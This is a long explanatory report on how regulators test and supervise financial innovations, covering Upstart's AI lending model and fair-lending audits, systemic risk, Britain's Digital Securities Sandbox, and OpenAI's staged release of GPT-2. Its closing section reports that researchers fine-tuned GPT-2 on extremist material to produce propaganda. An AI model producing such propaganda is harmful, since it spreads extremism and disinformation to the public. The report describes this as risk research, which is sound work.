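Upstart launched its platform in 2014. Banks use its model to make loans, which they either keep or pass on to investors. According to Upstart (2020), the model by then used more than 800 variables and had been trained on more than nine million repayment events. Many come from ordinary credit records, but other variables concern an applicant's work and education, including which college they attended.

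The model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. Early repayment also costs investors money, because they lose future interest payments. A pricing program turns this prediction into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan. If the APR is above every eligible bank's maximum, the software declines the application. The same prediction therefore determines both price and approval. If the highest maximum is 35%, the software offers an expensive loan to an applicant priced at 34% but declines one priced at 36%.

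The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. At the time, regulators applied it to unintended as well as deliberate discrimination. A lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking rule that put one group at a disadvantage, if the rule served no legitimate business need or if a less harmful rule would have served that need equally well. Upstart argued that nobody knew how much testing a lender had to do to show that an AI model met this standard.

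### The 2017 letter

The CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, on 14 September 2017. Staff wrote that they had no present intention of recommending action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over Upstart's underwriting model (CFPB, 2017). The letter was to last three years and covered only the model Upstart had described. Staff could withdraw it at any time, for instance if Upstart altered the product, and could act retrospectively if the company had given them inaccurate information.

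In return, Upstart had to report regularly on the applications it received, how it decided which to approve, and how it would reduce the risks to consumers. The CFPB also wanted to know whether the model gave more credit to people lenders had traditionally underserved. Upstart agreed to a confidential compliance plan and sent results every quarter. When the CFPB renewed the letter in November 2020, it also required Upstart to research less discriminatory versions of the model, as findknowdo's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* reports.

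The published letter set no limit on the number of customers. According to Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) of the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, Upstart had one bank partner when it received the letter and eight by early 2020. In 2021 its partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. If the model had priced 1% of those loans too high, borrowers would have overpaid on 13,000 loans.

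Regulators supervised the lender without confining it to a small test, and its scale made some harms easier to measure. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. A 500-customer test would probably miss it, while a platform with hundreds of thousands of applicants could measure it precisely every quarter. At that scale, the choice of what to measure mattered more than the number of customers.

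### What Upstart reported

The CFPB published the main results in 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average APR on approved loans was 16% lower. Across every race, ethnicity and sex that Upstart tested, approvals were 23% to 29% higher and APRs were 15% to 17% lower. Applicants with credit scores of 620 to 660, just below the range that lenders usually prefer, were about twice as likely to get a loan.

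The "traditional model" was a hypothetical one that Upstart built for the comparison. Upstart followed specifications it had agreed with the CFPB, using a standard statistical method and only conventional credit information. Upstart also ran the simulations, and the CFPB did not repeat them. The CFPB disclosed this publicly and warned that neither the letter nor the results amounted to an endorsement.

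The CFPB also reported that the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan. Upstart described the procedure in a 2020 reply to five senators, which is appended to the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. For each group, Upstart compared the disparity under its own model with that under the traditional model. It had to investigate further only if its own model's disparity was worse by more than a set margin, so the reported result does not mean that the model treated the groups equally.

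Upstart passed this test for every group in all eight quarters of 2018 and 2019. In 2019, its model approved 46% more white applicants and 46% more Black applicants than the traditional model did, so the ratio between the two groups' approval rates was the same under both models.

The compliance plan required a second check only if Upstart failed the first, but Upstart ran it voluntarily. It tested whether members of a group defaulted less often than the model predicted, which would suggest that Upstart was charging them for risk they did not pose. Among borrowers with the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted about as often as others, or slightly more. This is useful evidence against systematic overcharging, but it covers only people who got loans, because nobody can observe whether the applicants Upstart declined would have repaid.

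### Same applicant, different college

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center tried something much simpler. Its staff went to Upstart's public website and asked for quotes for fictional people who differed only in where they had studied. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a degree in computer science, a salary of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings, who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. These are the five-year quotes in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020):

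| College | APR | Upfront fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | about $42,290 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | about $44,010 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | about $45,790 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and most students at New Mexico State are Hispanic. The Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate over five years, and $583 more over three years.

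The quotes are good evidence that the college affected the price, because nothing else varied. Upstart disputed the group's findings and conclusions, but Senate staff noted that the company had not denied charging the Howard graduate more. The quotes are weaker evidence about race, because a white graduate of Howard would have received the same quote as a Black one. Quotes for three colleges cannot show how Black borrowers fared on average, although the Student Borrower Protection Center wrote that its other comparisons gave consistent results. The quotes also do not show whether Howard graduates were more likely to default.

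Upstart told the senators that its model grouped colleges mainly by the average test scores of their incoming students and did not use the colleges' names. It argued that these groups were less correlated with race than ordinary credit scores were. Black people made up 18% of its applicants from colleges in the lowest group and 11% in the highest. For credit scores, the figures were 25% in the lowest band and 8% in the highest. Using college data could therefore have narrowed the racial gap if it made the model rely less on credit scores.

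Welbeck and Kaufman replied that the grouping put nearly all historically Black colleges in the lower half. Howard had been the only one in the upper half when their group ran its test, so graduates of the others might have received worse quotes. They also objected to judging borrowers by the scores of students who might have enrolled years after them. Neither side published how the gap would have changed if the same model had ignored college, which would have settled the effect on race.

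The outside test nevertheless led to a correction. After the senators' inquiry and talks with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores. It used graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted them so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group were on average equal to the rest. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for similar colleges, the model now treats the college as 10% above average overall.

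The CFPB had been receiving quarterly reports for more than two years when a few queries on a public website prompted this change. The CFPB may have known how the model used colleges, but its main test measured the combined effect of all the variables against a traditional model, so it could miss the effect of any one variable.

### An independent monitor

In December 2020, Upstart and the two organisations appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. The firm worked with specialists in statistics and machine learning, and had access to the model and its data. It published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. The first mainly covered the law and the history, and the November 2021 report contained the first test results.

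For that report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Relman Colfax ran applications from early 2021 through the model. The firm gave every applicant the same loan amount and term so differences in what people asked for would not affect the results. Since Upstart did not ask applicants their race, the firm used estimates based on their surnames and where they lived.

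For approvals, the firm calculated the adverse impact ratio:

approval rate of the group / approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.90. The firm treated anything below 0.90 as large enough to matter, provided it was also unlikely to be due to chance. For prices, it used the standardised mean difference:

(group's average APR − comparison group's average APR) / standard deviation of APRs

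The threshold here was 0.30 standard deviations. If APRs had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a group's average APR could be up to 1.8 points higher before the firm counted the difference as significant.

The approval ratio for Black applicants fell below the threshold. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher prices, though none of these differences reached 0.30. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes an Upstart executive as saying, when the monitoring ended, that the monitoring firm had confirmed the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". That overstates the result, because the monitoring firm found disparities but judged them too small to pursue.

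Relman Colfax chose not to adjust for applicants' creditworthiness. If a model relied heavily on a credit score that put Black applicants at a disadvantage, comparing only people with equal scores would remove the gap and any reason to look for a better score. But an unadjusted gap does not by itself show that Upstart treated anyone unfairly. Relman Colfax stressed that the gap was not evidence of a violation and said it had often found similar ones in other lenders' models. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the disparity was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities."

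The firm also checked whether any variable was a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It found no sign of this in individual variables, but it could not check the combinations the model forms internally, where two harmless-looking facts might together reveal a person's race.

### How the findings fit together

| Who tested | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart, for the CFPB | Upstart's model and a hypothetical traditional model | Every group gained, with no disparity needing further analysis |
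| Student Borrower Protection Center | Quotes for identical people from different colleges | The Howard graduate paid about $3,500 more |
| Relman Colfax, on prices | Average APRs of different groups | Gaps too small to count as significant |
| Relman Colfax, on approvals | Approval rates of different groups | A significant gap for Black applicants |

An invented example shows how all four results can be true. Suppose a traditional model would approve 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. Upstart's model raises both figures by 46%, to 584 and 438. Upstart passes the CFPB's test because the ratio between the two groups' approval rates is unchanged. Black applicants are also better off, with 138 more loans than under the traditional model.

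But the adverse impact ratio was 0.75 under the traditional model and is still 0.75. Relman Colfax would count that as a significant gap, and in absolute terms the gap has grown from 100 loans to 146. If ten of the 438 Black borrowers went to Howard, they could each pay thousands of dollars more than similar graduates of New York University with hardly any effect on the average price for the other 428. (Upstart had also changed how it used college data before Relman Colfax began testing, so the firm's results neither confirm nor refute the earlier quotes.)

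Comparing Upstart's model with a traditional one is the right way to judge whether borrowers are better off with Upstart, but a poor way to look for discrimination, because a new model can pass by being no worse than an old one whose results were already unequal. Senate staff made this objection in 2020. They thought Upstart should have compared Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants, and they urged the CFPB to end the letter. The CFPB renewed it four months after the staff's review became public.

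### A fairer model and the dispute over accuracy

A gap in approvals is more troubling if the lender could have avoided part of it. Relman Colfax therefore searched for a version of the model that would narrow the gap and still predict repayment well. It removed different combinations of variables, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and retrained the model each time. In its third report, Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4.

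| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both would have improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have raised the ratio for every tested group to at least 0.90. The profit figures probably make the alternatives look worse than they would be in practice, because they wrongly assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly. The firm considered Model 4 too inaccurate to recommend. It would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults essentially as well as the existing model. Model 2 was slightly less accurate only on the combined measure, which also covers early repayment.

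Whether Model 2 was good enough depends on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Upstart measures accuracy by training its model on part of its data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held back. The error varies from one part to another. Relman Colfax used this variation to calculate a range of about ten points either side of the average error. If an alternative model's average error fell inside that range, the firm presumed the alternative would serve Upstart's business as well as the existing model.

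Upstart objected that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It compares two models directly on the same parts of the data. The following invented errors show why this can give a different answer:

| Part held back | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 485 |
| B | 500 | 505 |
| C | 520 | 525 |
| D | 490 | 495 |
| E | 510 | 515 |
| Average | 500 | 505 |

The alternative is worse by five points every time, so it is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method. By Relman Colfax's method, the alternative's average of 505 falls within the existing model's range of about 493 to 507, so the firm would accept it.

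Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a bank. Relman Colfax wanted to know that, and it had some evidence that small differences do not last. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The firm was cautious about this result because it had used some of the later data to choose which variables to remove.

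The firm's range is an imperfect measure of what matters commercially, because its width depends partly on how many times Upstart repeats the test. With 15 repetitions instead of five, the range would shrink from about ten points to about five, though the banks' tolerance for error would not change. Model 2 would still have narrowly qualified. A limit on lost profit, agreed before anyone saw the results, might have been easier for both sides to defend.

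Upstart and Relman Colfax never resolved the dispute. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender that insists on no loss of accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because its existing model has been tuned for accuracy. Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on outside investors, who care a great deal about accurate predictions. Upstart also developed its own method for reducing disparities, which Relman Colfax did not verify.

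Upstart accepted nearly all of the firm's other recommendations. It adopted the 0.90 threshold, improved the tests it runs before each update, and began searching for alternatives whenever it found a significant gap. It also let outsiders publish unfavourable findings about a commercially valuable model, which few companies have done.

The record on catching harm early is mixed. Relman Colfax found a gap that the CFPB's main test could not have flagged, and good evidence that Upstart could have avoided some of it. But Relman Colfax reported the gap in the same year that Upstart's partners made 1.3 million loans. It is unclear whether Upstart later reduced the gap, because the final report describes new procedures but gives no new approval figures.

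### A model that kept changing

Relman Colfax never formally recommended Model 2, because Upstart updated its own model before the firm finished its analysis. By then, Model 2 was a fairer version of a model Upstart no longer used. The firm could only recommend that Upstart apply the same methods to its current and later models.

This was predictable. Upstart had told the CFPB in 2020 that it had released nine major versions since 2014, roughly one every nine months, and many minor ones. Relman Colfax published its first test results eleven months after its appointment, and its analysis of alternatives ten months after that. The work was slow partly because Relman Colfax had to protect Upstart's commercial secrets, which made the review much more laborious than a confidential one by a regulator would be.

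Frequent updates are not necessarily bad for customers. Upstart says each year's model approved more people at lower prices. But a favourable result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next, and new variables could reintroduce a problem that an earlier change had removed.

The CFPB tried to deal with this in the 2020 letter by requiring Upstart to report significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022, Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add a significant number of variables. The CFPB needed time to evaluate them, so Upstart asked it to end the letter. The CFPB did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). Upstart could then change its model without waiting for the CFPB's approval.

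In exchange, the regulator was again free to take action against Upstart, and the law on discrimination still applied. Relman Colfax also continued its work for almost two more years. There is no public evidence that the new variables harmed anyone. Still, the episode shows a weakness in voluntary supervision, because a company can leave when the regulator most wants to look closely.

The FCA has more leverage over firms in its sandbox than the CFPB had over Upstart. A British firm that finds its sandbox review too slow cannot leave and keep serving the same customers, because its restricted authorisation covers only the test. Upstart and its partners did not need the CFPB's letter to lend, so the agency could make supervision attractive by offering legal comfort, but it could not use the letter to stop the company from growing or changing.

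### Payactiv and the end of the schemes

The CFPB had a separate sandbox for companies that wanted approval of a particular product. One of them was Payactiv, which lets workers draw some of their wages before payday. It left in June 2022 because it wanted to change its fees. Upstart gave up its letter the same month for a similar reason. The CFPB had already warned Payactiv about public statements that implied official endorsement.

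Companies may be tempted to make such statements because customers who hear that a federal regulator has approved a product may assume that somebody has checked whether it is safe or good value. The regulator may only have considered how one law applies to it. Investors may draw a similar conclusion, as the British evidence on funding suggests. The CFPB had tried to prevent this in Upstart's case by stating, when it announced the 2017 letter, that it was not endorsing any variables or modelling techniques.

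But few borrowers will see a disclaimer in a regulator's document. A condition on the firm's own advertising would be more useful, especially if the regulator could end the approval when the firm violated that condition. Otherwise, a test meant to protect customers could make them less careful.

In 2022 the CFPB concluded that its no-action letters and its sandbox had been ineffective. This was a broad judgment of schemes that the CFPB had described in 2017 as meant to encourage innovations that would benefit consumers, and it does not show that the regulator learned nothing about harm. Upstart's quarterly reports gave the CFPB far more data than most sandbox tests produce, but the CFPB published only a few of the results and chose a comparison it could not use to answer the most important question about discrimination.

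The CFPB revived both schemes under new policies in January 2025. It withdrew those policies in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, before the revived schemes could build up a record of their own.

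## Why tests of single firms miss systemic risk

The schemes described so far tested or supervised one firm at a time and mostly looked for harm to that firm's customers. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads across firms or markets. A product can be safe in every small firm that offers it but dangerous once a whole market depends on it.

### Ten lenders and one credit model

Suppose ten start-ups each lend £2,000 to 500 customers in a sandbox. All ten buy their credit model from the same supplier. The model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and about 3% do, while the economy is growing. Every lender passes its test, graduates and grows until it has £1 billion in loans.

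Then a recession begins. The supplier built the model on data from good years, when people who lost a job soon found another. Defaults now rise to 15%. If the lenders recover nothing from defaulters, each loses £150 million. Each has only £50 million of interest coming in and £80 million of its own capital to cover the loss, so all ten fail. People who had planned to refinance with one of them can't, and some default on their other debts too.

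Suppose ten lenders each rely on a model that has a 10% chance of failing in a recession. On average, one lender fails, whether or not they share a model. But the chance that all ten fail together is 10% if they share a model, and one in ten billion (0.1^10) if each has its own and the models fail independently. Even if a test of one lender included a recession, it would show only how that lender coped, not whether the other nine would fail at the same time.

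Combining the ten tests would not help much, because the lenders made all 5,000 loans in the same good conditions. Pooling results does make rare harms easier to find, which is one attraction of the FCA's stablecoin cohort. But the regulator would learn more by asking each lender who supplied its model, then having the supplier run it on data from the last recession, neither of which requires live customers.

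### How else trouble spreads

Customers can bring down a sound firm by withdrawing together. Suppose a savings app keeps 10% of deposits in cash and lends out the rest for a year. That is enough cash in a normal week, but if a similar app fails, customers have good reason to withdraw, because whoever asks last may get nothing. If they ask for 30% of deposits, an app with £100,000 of deposits must sell £20,000 of loans, which will hardly affect the price. If twenty apps with £5 billion each face the same demand, they must sell £20 billion of loans at once. The price falls, and other firms that hold similar loans look insolvent. A test of one small app misses this because no similar app has failed during the test, and the app's loan sales would be too small to move the market even if its customers panicked.

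Trouble can also arise between companies that share a task. One company might run an app, a second keep the record of who owns what, and a third hold the money. Each can do its part correctly, as far as it can tell, while the companies' records stop matching.

Established firms may react to the newcomer as well. If a start-up takes a bank's safest borrowers, the bank still has branches to pay for, and may replace the lost income by lending to riskier people. The extra risk would not appear in the start-up's final report, because it is at the bank. And the bank probably hasn't noticed a start-up with only 500 customers.

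### Allen's criticism and the defence

Hilary Allen has argued since 2019 that sandboxes make such problems more likely. In *Sandbox Boundaries*, Allen (2019) points out that the rules they relax are typically meant to protect consumers or the stability of the financial system. Allen thought the best justification for relaxing them was that regulators would learn about new technology, but doubted that the learning would spread. Countries compete for fintech firms, which bring jobs and tax revenue. A regulator that wants to attract them has a reason to relax more rules than its rivals do and to keep what it learns to itself.

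One of Allen's examples was the CFPB's 2018 sandbox plan, in which the agency claimed it could protect firms from state and federal enforcement and from private lawsuits. Twenty-two state attorneys general objected that it had no such power. Events since 2019 only partly support the prediction. The FCA, which started the competition, still requires authorisation for a test. The evidence on cooperation is more discouraging. An international network of regulators invited firms to test in several countries at once, and Allen reports that only two of the 38 applications led to a live test. Applicants had to satisfy every country's criteria separately, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that regulators were hoarding information.

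Allen also explains why sandbox firms are not typical of the market. Firms that already comply with the rules don't need a sandbox, and firms that think the rules don't apply to them stay away. A regulator that has championed a firm may be reluctant to share unflattering findings about it. Allen notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their areas of responsibility. In the example of the ten lenders, if five regulators each supervised two of them, the regulators might not realise that all ten used the same model.

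Defenders can rightly reply that small tests do no systemic damage, since the ten lenders had lent only £10 million between them when their tests ended. Defenders also say that regulators learn early from sandboxes. *Fintech Sandboxes* (Knight, 2021), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, says they provide "transparency and insight into the cutting edge of financial services".

The small size of a sandbox test keeps it from damaging the financial system, but it also makes systemic risk harder to find. A regulator could still learn something useful from how a product is built. For example, if a savings app funds one-year loans with money that customers can withdraw the next day, a regulator can expect a run without having seen one.

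Regulators may not act on what they learn in a sandbox. Allen cites a study by Doug Sarro, a law professor, of Canadian securities regulators that used sandboxes to oversee crypto trading platforms. Despite their early access, the regulators tended to act only on risks that resembled familiar ones, or after the harm to consumers had become serious and public. They also kept overseeing the platforms with sandbox tools long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox.

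### Peer-to-peer lending in China

China's peer-to-peer lending platforms, which were never in a sandbox, matched savers with borrowers online. The first opened in 2007, and about 5,000 operated in all. By November 2020 none were left. In August that year, Guo Shuqing, then head of the country's banking regulator, said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion).

Some peer-to-peer lending platforms were frauds. Ezubao took about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 investors, largely for projects that did not exist, before police closed it around the end of 2015. Many others started as real lenders but behaved like banks without a bank's capital. Savers were supposed to bear the loss if a borrower defaulted, but many platforms promised to cover losses, pooled savers' money, and funded long loans with short-term investments that they could repay only by attracting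 new money.

That worked while new money arrived. In the summer of 2018, a wave of platforms failed, and investors tried to withdraw their money from the others. Platforms that had met every withdrawal no longer could. Some borrowers stopped repaying because they expected their platform to collapse and their debt to disappear with it, which made the collapse more likely.

A test of one platform could have caught part of this. An inspector who phoned a sample of Ezubao's borrowers would probably have found that many were fictitious. An inspector who compared the length of a platform's loans with the length of its investments would have seen that it depended on new money. But a six-month test with 500 savers would not have shown how investors on one platform would respond when hundreds of others were in trouble.

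China's regulators had also recognized the risks in advance. In August 2016, two years before the wave of failures, they banned platforms from pooling money and guaranteeing returns. They also capped a person's borrowing at 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. The cap across platforms addressed a risk that no single platform could detect, though enforcing it required the platforms to share their records. But the industry already had thousands of platforms and millions of investors by then, so the rules came too late to correct the weakness before the market scaled up.

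### Synapse

Synapse was a much smaller failure, but it shows how a problem can arise between firms. The American company connected fintech apps to banks. A customer might deposit $1,000 in an app, which passed the money to a bank, and the bank held it in one account with thousands of other people's money. The bank knew the total, while Synapse kept the record of how much belonged to each customer.

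Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month, its main partner bank, Evolve, lost access to Synapse's systems and froze accounts because it could not tell who was owed what. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the bankruptcy trustee, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the gap because no bank had failed.

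These sums were far too small to threaten the American banking system. The failure was systemic only in the sense that trouble at one supplier spread to many apps, including some whose own software worked properly.

A test of one such app would probably have found no problem. Suppose the app owes its 500 customers $500,000, and the shared account holds $9 million instead of the $10 million it should. The app's records match Synapse's to the cent, and every withdrawal arrives on time. To find the missing $1 million, somebody has to add up what every app owes its customers and compare the total with the money at every bank. A regulator testing one app could have asked for that comparison, but that would have meant examining the supplier.

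In September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, proposed a fix that relied on recordkeeping rather than testing. Banks holding pooled customer accounts would have to record each customer's share and reconcile the records every day.

### A sandbox with limits on the total

Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS) tries to deal with systemic risk directly. The Bank of England and the FCA opened it in September 2024 for firms that want to record and settle trades in shares and bonds on distributed ledgers, which are databases shared between many computers. In settlement, the buyer gets the security and the seller gets the money. If a major settlement system fails, firms that have sold securities can't deliver them, and firms waiting for payment may be unable to pay others.

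The Bank of England's *Guidance on the operation of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2024) describes four "gates" that a firm goes through. At Gate 1, the regulators check that the firm is established in the UK and, generally, that existing rules prevent its preferred business model. They may also admit a firm that could lawfully operate outside the sandbox, if they want to observe its risks. This exception is closer to an explicit aim of detecting risks than anything in the FCA's original sandbox. The firm can then choose to test its systems, but not with real trades.

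Gate 2 allows live business within set limits. The firm attests that it meets the Bank's rules, and the Bank checks the areas of most concern: whether the firm can stay within its limits, whether a cyberattack would spread to other institutions, whether customers' assets are safe, and whether the firm could close in an orderly way. The firm needs enough capital to cover its risks and the cost of closing, or six months of operating expenses if that is more.

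At Gate 3, firms that meet stricter governance and risk management standards can receive higher limits. At Gate 4, firms leave the sandbox with full authorisation and no limits, under a permanent regime that does not exist yet.

The DSS limits each firm and also has an aggregate cap, which is a limit on the total volume of an activity across all firms in a scheme. These are the main figures in the Bank's guidance as updated in March 2025:

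| Asset | One firm at launch | One firm's maximum before Gate 3 | All firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government bonds (gilts) | £600 million | £1.25 billion | £8–13.1 billion |
| Sterling corporate bonds | £900 million | £1.5 billion | £17–28 billion |
| Asset-backed securities | £600 million | To be set | £8–16 billion |
| Short-term money market instruments | £300 million | To be set | £4.4–8.8 billion |
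| Shares in a FTSE 350 company | Case by case | Case by case | 6% of the company's shares |

The aggregate cap can restrict firms even when each is within its own limit. If 18 firms each held £1.25 billion of gilts, the total would be £22.5 billion, above the £13.1 billion cap. The Bank would have to refuse some of them an increase even if all had behaved perfectly. In the ten-lender example, an aggregate cap of £500 million would have limited the losses from the faulty model to £75 million, even if nobody had noticed that the lenders shared it.

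The Bank decides whether to raise a limit, and the evidence it requires depends on the size of the increase. To move up within the Gate 2 range, a firm must show that it expects enough business to need a higher limit, but it does not have to meet a higher standard of safety. To go beyond that range, it must pass Gate 3. The Bank then consults the FCA and sets the new limit based on the remaining capacity, the number of firms and market conditions. For the aggregate cap, the Bank considers the risks it has observed, how resilient the firms are and how many have gone live. It plans to review its whole approach to limits within three years of the launch.

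The aggregate cap mainly serves to contain risks, but it can't contain all of them. The Bank acknowledges that the danger of a cyberattack spreading depends on how good a firm's defences are rather than how much business it does. The limits also apply to the stock of securities, and the regulators don't expect to limit trading. A bank can use a sandbox bond as collateral for a loan, and the lender may be able to pledge the same bond again, so £1 billion of bonds could support several billion pounds of borrowing outside the sandbox.

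These links also make the DSS more informative than a sealed test. The Bank of England and FCA's *BoE FCA joint approach to the Digital Securities Sandbox* explains that the regulators want outside firms to deal with sandbox firms in broadly the normal way. Some of the connections through which trouble spreads will therefore exist in the sandbox too.

The regulators' powers also cover companies that supply a sandbox firm or use its services. If several firms relied on one software supplier that the Bank did not routinely supervise, the Bank could still demand information from it. No American regulator had such a complete view of Synapse and all the apps and banks connected to it.

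### The EU chose different limits

The European Union's pilot regime for securities on distributed ledgers, which has applied since March 2023, mostly limits the size of what firms can trade. A company's shares qualify only if the company is worth less than €500 million, and a bond issue must generally be below €1 billion. Each operator can admit new securities only while the total on its system stays within €6 billion. If the total reaches €9 billion, the operator must start moving the business to an ordinary system.

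The EU sets no cap across all operators, so ten of them could reach €60 billion together. It relies instead on keeping large companies out. A failed pilot system therefore won't interrupt trading in the shares of Europe's biggest banks, but nobody will learn how trading in such shares works on the new technology. Britain lets in a small part of the largest companies and of the government bond market, which is riskier but closer to the conditions a permanent regime would have to handle.

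Few firms have joined the EU pilot. In April 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) skipped its annual report on the pilot because no firm had been authorised, according to DLA Piper's *ESMA suggests amendments to the DLT Pilot Regime to make it permanent* (2025). By June 2025, ESMA counted three authorised operators with minimal live trading. It considered the thresholds restrictive, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the €6 billion limit to €100 billion.

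Low limits may well have kept firms away, and the proposal to raise them is an attempt to attract business, the kind of competition Allen predicted. But no firm has come near the current limits, so the pilot provides no evidence that higher ones would be safe. Regulators would have to judge the proposal's effect on stability without much help from the pilot.

### Live activity has only just begun

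The British scheme is not far ahead. Sixteen firms had passed Gate 1 by May 2026, but none had reached live activity, according to the FCA and Bank of England's *The future of tokenisation* (2026). The two regulators were premature in describing what was happening in the sandbox as "real activity of meaningful size".

HSBC's platform became the first approved to go live that July, according to The Trade's *HSBC approved for Bank of England's digital sandbox* (2026). The government plans to use the platform for a trial issue of digital gilts in early 2027. ClearToken and the London Stock Exchange Group have since received approval. By 7 December, 18 firms were working with the regulators and these three could do live business, according to The Rupture Brief's *Bank of England and FCA Promise a Permanent Tokenized-Securities Regime by Mid-2028* (2026).

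The Bank of England does not appear to have raised any limit. Its original timetable put the first opportunity to pass Gate 3 in early 2026, but no firm was live then, so none could have qualified. Its *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard* is supposed to show how much of the aggregate cap the Bank has allocated, but that section was still empty on 19 November 2026.

The regulators have not announced any systemic risk found through live activity either, but they have had less than five months to find one. They will also need to watch a new connection between firms, which since 30 June 2026 have been able to apply to settle trades in approved stablecoins. The Bank had earlier excluded stablecoins as riskier than commercial bank money. If several sandbox firms chose the same stablecoin and its holders rushed to redeem it, settlement could stop at all of those firms at once. The Bank approves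 each stablecoin for each firm, so it could notice such a concentration.

The government will ask Parliament to extend the sandbox from December 2028 to January 2032, according to EconoTimes' *UK Launches Project Athena, Seeks Digital Securities Sandbox Extension to 2032* (2026). Three more years would improve the chances of seeing how these systems cope with a market shock. But The Rupture Brief reports that the regulators want near-final rules for the permanent regime by mid-2028, so a shock in 2030 would come too late to influence the first version of those rules.

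## What limited release of AI models has revealed

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released only a weak version at first, then three stronger ones over the next nine months while it watched how people used them.

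### GPT-2, one size at a time

The versions differed in their number of parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. Larger versions generally wrote better. The last column shows how credible people found each version's writing in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
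| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Once OpenAI released a version, anyone could download it. Each stage therefore limited how capable the model was but not how many people used it, and OpenAI could not withdraw a version that proved harmful.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for problems between releases. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. OpenAI also partnered with four research institutions, which studied the larger versions of the model before their public release.

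The partners found real hazards. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material, and it then produced propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. In one group that the Cornell researchers surveyed, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, OpenAI reported in August. (A person had helped to choose which of GPT-2's articles they saw.)

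OpenAI also built software that detected about 95% of the text written by the largest version of GPT-2. Where machine-written text is rare, a detector this accurate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a forum are machine-written, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 950 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 4,950 written by people. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

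Staff saw some people on the forums discussing misuse but found no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. Most of these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that criminal groups and governments are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

In November, OpenAI released the largest version, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also noted that this version's credibility score was only slightly higher than the previous one's. Withholding the model would have achieved less and less, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated it.

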